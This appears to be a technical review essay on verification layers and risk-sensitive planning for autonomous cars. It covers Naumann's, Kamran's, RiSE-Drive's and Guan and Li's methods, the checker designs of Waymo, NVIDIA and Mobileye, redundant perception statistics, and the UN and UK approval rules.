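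### Using probability for comfort only

A car can also use probabilities to drive less cautiously while leaving them out of its safety check. In Naumann's system, a worst-case check always keeps an emergency manoeuvre available, and a separate planner chooses the speed. The planner accepts a speed that could require harder braking if that braking is unlikely to be needed. Naumann demonstrated this in a simulation of a junction from Orzechowski and colleagues' study, where a building hid one arm.

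| Chance that a hidden car forces a reaction | What the ego vehicle does | Braking it may need |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Keeps its speed | Possibly over 5 m/s² |
| 1% | Slows to about half its speed | About 4 m/s² |
| 10% | Slows further | About 2 m/s² |
| 80% | Plans to stop, but accelerates once the way is safe | A smooth stop |

Orzechowski and colleagues' planner drives the same way in all four cases, holding its speed and then braking at 4 m/s² when the check requires it. Naumann's planner adapts to the road. Where only a car or two passes each day, it risks a very rare emergency stop instead of slowing down every time. If the estimated probability is wrong, the passengers feel more hard stops, but the guarantee still holds as long as the brakes perform as assumed.

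Naumann set these probabilities by hand and showed planned speeds for single scenes, not average results over many crossings. A real car would need traffic counts for each junction and time of day. The approach also can't help at the walled junction with only 30 m of view, because the check never approves a crossing there. Naumann recognizes that junctions with severely blocked views need a further rule that lets the car edge into the conflict zone, but does not develop one. A car that edges forward relies on other drivers to see it and brake, so even a strict layer must assume they will if the car is ever to cross such a junction.

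## How far do these methods carry over to cars on public roads?

In Kamran's junction simulator, the other drivers followed a formula, and the sensor noise stayed within the limits that the verification layer was designed for. Neither condition is guaranteed in real traffic. Kamran's thesis gets a step closer to real conditions with a policy that learned to merge onto a highway from recordings of real drivers. Companies have gone much further, and some of their cars already combine a learned planner with a separate checker, but the companies publish little about how often the checker intervenes.

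### Learning to merge from recordings

The recordings come from the public Interaction dataset and show highway merges in Germany and China. Kamran cut them into short scenarios, each ending when the merging car was 20 m past the conflict zone. The training data include the merging car's position, speed and acceleration at each time step, and the positions and speeds of the nearest highway cars ahead of it and behind it. The reward is 0.1 for completing the merge and −0.001 for every time step before that. It includes no collision penalty, and the recorded drivers never crashed, so the policy had no examples of what to avoid.

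Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings. The policy cannot try out actions during training, so the algorithm may overestimate the value of actions that no recorded driver took. Kamran used batch-constrained Q-learning, which limits this problem by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

The success of a merge depends on whether the other driver gives way. Kamran labelled each driver's intention in hindsight, as cooperative if the driver ended up behind the merging car and uncooperative if the driver ended up ahead. One policy always received these labels and another never did. A third received them in training except when both cars were due to reach the conflict zone at nearly the same time, which is when intentions are hardest to judge. These are the success rates on the Chinese recordings, without the verification layer.

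| Policy | Intentions known in the test | Intentions unknown in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with every label | 90% | – |
| Trained with some labels hidden | 85% | 80% |
| Trained without labels | – | 75% |

Kamran does not give the number of test scenarios or mention keeping them out of the training data. All four rates are multiples of 5%, so there may have been only 20 scenarios. If so, the difference between 75% and 80% is one scenario.

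With the verification layer on, the collisions stopped, and the thesis reports a 100% success rate. With 20 scenarios, that would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 14%. Kamran acknowledges that the layer avoided collisions through uncomfortable emergency manoeuvres, but doesn't report how uncomfortable they were on average or how long merging took on average. The reported results therefore don't show whether the layer made the car too cautious.

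Kamran also gave the policy wrong information, labelling uncooperative drivers as cooperative. The thesis illustrates this test with one episode. Without the layer, the car tried to get ahead of a driver who would not yield, began to brake at 3.0 seconds and crashed at 5.2 seconds. With the layer, it began to brake at 2.9 seconds and merged behind the other car. Braking 0.1 seconds earlier can hardly explain the difference, so the layer probably prevented the crash by braking harder. As expected, the layer coped with the wrong label, because it does not use drivers' intentions.

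### Traffic that cannot react

In these tests, every car except the ego vehicle repeated its recorded movements, whatever the ego vehicle did.

Replay can make a policy look worse or better than it is. Suppose the real merging car waited, so the driver behind the gap kept going at 10 m/s. If the policy merges into the gap, the replayed car hits it, although a real driver might have braked. Suppose instead that the driver slowed to 7 m/s to let the real car in. The replayed car then slows down even if the policy stays back and shows no sign of merging. Replay thus favours policies that do what the recorded merging driver did, and Kamran notes that an exact copy would never collide.

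The labels have a similar problem. A driver who ended up behind the merging car may have been courteous or been forced to yield when the car pushed in. Kamran treats the intention as fixed for the whole episode, but the label records an outcome that also depended on what the merging car did.

Kamran did not count collisions as failures of the policy if another car hit the ego vehicle before it reached the conflict zone. This is reasonable because replayed cars cannot brake in response. But it also excludes rear-end crashes after a sudden stop at the end of the merging lane, the crashes that excess caution is most likely to cause. The 100% success rate therefore does not show that the layer's emergency stops are safe for the traffic behind.

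Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the same reason for not relying on replay, and describes simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds to the car. But those responses come from a model of human drivers, which matters most and is hardest to check when the car does something that no recorded driver did.

### Choosing among whole trajectories

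Kamran's junction policy picked one of three jerks every 0.3 seconds, so the layer could check each one. Many newer planners are end-to-end systems, in which one trained network turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds. Often one part of the network proposes dozens of paths, and another part scores them and picks one.

Verification can still work, since Althoff and Dolan's method already checks complete trajectories. A checker could reject unsafe candidates, much as masking removes unsafe actions, but it would need a fail-safe manoeuvre if it rejected them all. It also needs the positions of the other cars, which an end-to-end network may not output because it can go from images to a path without listing any objects.

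The risk level can move into the scoring. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, presented at a conference in November 2026, took an existing camera-based planner called DrivoR and replaced only the part that scores its candidates. For each of 64 candidates, the new part imagines four ways in which the scene could develop and estimates how well the candidate would turn out in each. It then predicts ten quantiles of the outcome and ranks the candidates by

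score = mean − 0.5 × (mean − CVaR) − 0.1 × σ,

where CVaR uses α = 0.2 and σ is the standard deviation across the four imagined futures. With ten quantiles, CVaR is the average of the lowest two. Take a candidate with eight quantiles at 0.95 and two at 0.35. Its mean is 0.83 and its CVaR 0.35, so it scores 0.59 before the deduction for σ. A duller candidate with all ten quantiles at 0.80 scores 0.80 and wins, despite its lower mean.

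Zhao and colleagues tested the planner on three benchmarks built from real driving data. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark and measure | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM-v1, overall | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| – avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| – progress | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| NAVSIM-v2 hard scenes, overall | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| – avoiding at-fault collisions, second stage | 90.2 | 91.5 |
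| – progress, second stage | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| HUGSIM, overall | 35.7 | 39.5 |
| – share of the route completed | 49.8 | 50.1 |

On the two NAVSIM tests, the planner became safer and its progress score fell by about a point or less. The researchers describe this as more cautious selection. The caution is hardly excessive on NAVSIM-v1, where human drivers scored 87.5 for progress, lower than either version of the planner. In HUGSIM, where the planner's actions change what its cameras see next, the car completed only half of its route on average, so neither version is close to being able to drive on a real road.

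Weighing risk accounted for only about an eighth of the improvement. The researchers started from a stripped-down DrivoR and added their components one at a time, which raised the NAVSIM-v1 score by 2.3 points and the NAVSIM-v2 score by 5.7. The risk-sensitive ranking contributed 0.3 and 0.7 of those points. Predicting how the scene develops and predicting a distribution both helped more. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.3 could be due to chance.

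The meaning of α is also unclear here. The four imagined futures count equally in training, so the worst fifth of a candidate's outcomes is the worst of the four. A hazard that appears in only one future gets a weight of 25%, whether it happens in one drive in ten or one in a million. NAVSIM-v1 is a poor test for this kind of error because its traffic does not react either.

### Correcting a finished policy

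Companies are unlikely to retrain a large driving model every time it fails. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the trained policy unchanged and add a correction only where the policy would eventually crash the car but the crash can still be avoided.

The method needs two estimates, F and G. F estimates whether the original policy will stay safe from the current state. To learn it, the researchers run the policy in simulation and label every state 1 if the drive ends without a collision or road departure. Otherwise, they label the states up to the failure 0. They then train a network to predict these labels. G estimates whether a correction could bring the car back to a state that the original policy can handle, and its value is lower the longer the return takes. A second network learns the corrections by trial and error,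 with a reward of 1 for each successful return and 0 otherwise.

On the road, the correction switches on when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and switches off when F rises above 0.9. The gap between the two F thresholds keeps the correction from switching on and off rapidly. When the correction is off, the car drives as it did before.

Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a state that is safe under the original policy or recoverable. The proof assumes that F and G are exact and that each action has only one possible result. The tested system uses learned estimates based on drives of limited length, so the proof does not cover it.

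They tested it on 1,708 scenarios from the nuPlan dataset and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that changed the whole network.

| | Original policy | With corrections | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired, of 244 | – | 117 | 111 |
| New failures, of 1,464 safe scenarios | – | 13 | 593 |
| Total failures | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The abstract reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but the reduction is 43% when the 13 new failures are included. The retrained network did so badly partly because its retraining used only scenarios where the original policy had failed. Mixing in ordinary driving would have made the comparison fairer.

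Unlike the companies, Guan and Li publish how often their system intervenes. In the scenarios that the original policy handled safely, the correction was active for 1.2% of the driving time and switched on in about 85 scenarios (5.8%). All 13 new failures must come from these 85, since the car otherwise drives as before. Needless corrections therefore caused a failure in about 15% of the scenarios where they occurred. A needless intervention by Kamran's layer makes the drive slower and less comfortable, but one by Guan and Li's system can cause a crash, because nothing verifies the correction.

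In one scenario, the original policy slowed down for a red light and collided with a car coming from the side. The corrected policy sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and got past with about half a metre to spare. But the other car was replaying a recorded drive, in which it had responded to a different car from the one the policy controlled. Guan and Li also do not say whether the corrected policy still obeyed the light, and they define "safe" only as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

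### What companies put in their cars

At least three large developers describe pairing a learned planner with a separate component that checks it or backs it up. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a generative model proposes trajectories and an onboard validation layer verifies them. The model also outputs objects and road layout explicitly, so the layer can check the trajectories against them. Waymo's software chief argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks.

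Unlike Kamran's layer, Waymo's is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, as Waymo said in August 2026. The company also called it a "hard backstop" that enforces physical limits and traffic laws. A learned checker may judge unusual scenes better than a fixed formula and refuse fewer harmless actions, but nobody can prove its decisions correct in the way that Kamran's two tests allow. It may also be less independent than the word "separate" suggests, because Waymo says the same underlying model produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If that model overlooks a cyclist, both the trajectory and the signals meant to check it could be wrong.

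In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes an end-to-end system running in parallel with a "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car whose driver assistance requires human supervision. According to NVIDIA, the safety-certified stack has its own perception and planning, so it could detect an object that the end-to-end system missed. Neither document explains how the car selects between the two systems when their outputs conflict.

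Mobileye uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which sets safe distances with fixed formulas. It is the most open of the three about excess caution. Its example is a street lined with parked cars, where the safest car would crawl along in case a child rode out, and would block the traffic behind it. Mobileye (2026) says that its Drive system is in over 60% of the vehicles with permits for testing driverless operation in Germany, so its approach to caution already matters outside simulators.

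None of these documents reports how often the checker overrides the planner, how hard the car brakes when it does, or how many of the overrides were unnecessary. Waymo probably has such figures, because its automated evaluation system looks for uncomfortable braking in the millions of miles its cars drive each week. Without these figures, outsiders can compare crash rates but cannot tell whether a car hesitates because its planner is overly cautious or because its checker is strict.

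### When the sensors miss something

Every checker described here starts from a list of surrounding objects. Its other assumptions can be bounded. Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake, and a speed limit gives at least a reasonable guess at how fast a hidden driver might approach. Perception errors cannot be bounded in this way, because no safety margin covers an object that the sensors miss altogether.

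Assuming the worst case does not help either, because an undetected vehicle could then be anywhere in the visible part of the road, including directly ahead, and no action would ever pass the check.

Mobileye therefore uses formulas that are meant to guarantee that its decisions never cause a crash, but aims only to make perception failures very rare. To do that, it builds one perception system from cameras and another from radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. If each system misses a critical object once in 10,000 encounters and the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million.

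Independence also makes testing far easier. To show with 95% confidence that both systems miss the same object less than once in 100 million encounters, engineers would need about 300 million encounters without such a miss. If the systems fail independently, it is enough to show that each misses less than one object in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 encounters per system without a miss. But if 1% of each system's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray or an oddly shaped load, both miss the same object about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as if their misses were independent. Testing each system alone would not reveal this, so engineers would need to test the two together over about 300 million encounters.

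Two systems can also make a car more hesitant. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it misses fewer real ones but reacts to the false alarms of both. If each system gives one false alarm per 1,000 miles, the car brakes unnecessarily twice in that distance. If it brakes only when both agree, it avoids most false alarms but fails to brake for any obstacle that either system misses. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with any given sensors, engineers have to accept more of one to get less of the other. Their choice affects how cautious the car is before any policy or risk level is applied.

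### What the law asks for

New international rules for automated driving are nearly in place. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. The rules do not set a single performance figure that every car must reach, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes of the January draft.

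A related regulation, No. 185, covers vehicle approvals that the participating countries recognise from one another. The United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object in a notice of 30 July 2026, so the regulation was still a draft in early December. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The UN rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase, "careful and competent human drivers", and leaves the details to a separate statement of safety principles. Both comparisons set a minimum level of safety, but neither limits hesitation, because a car that waits far too long can still be as safe as a careful driver.

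Much depends on how regulators interpret "competent". In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison with a competent driver, and accepted that their methods may differ. For example, they could compare the car with a model of a reference driver, or examine the car's behaviour. If the model is used only to decide which crashes were avoidable, it will not detect needless waiting. A review of behaviour could count such waiting as a fault, because a competent driver does not wait 20 seconds at an empty junction.

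Mobileye still wants regulators to set the numbers that define reasonable risk, as they already do in part with speed limits. A manufacturer would benefit because a car that kept to the official numbers would be easier to defend after a crash. But those numbers would also determine how fast a checker must assume a hidden car is driving, and therefore how long every automated car waits beside a parked van.
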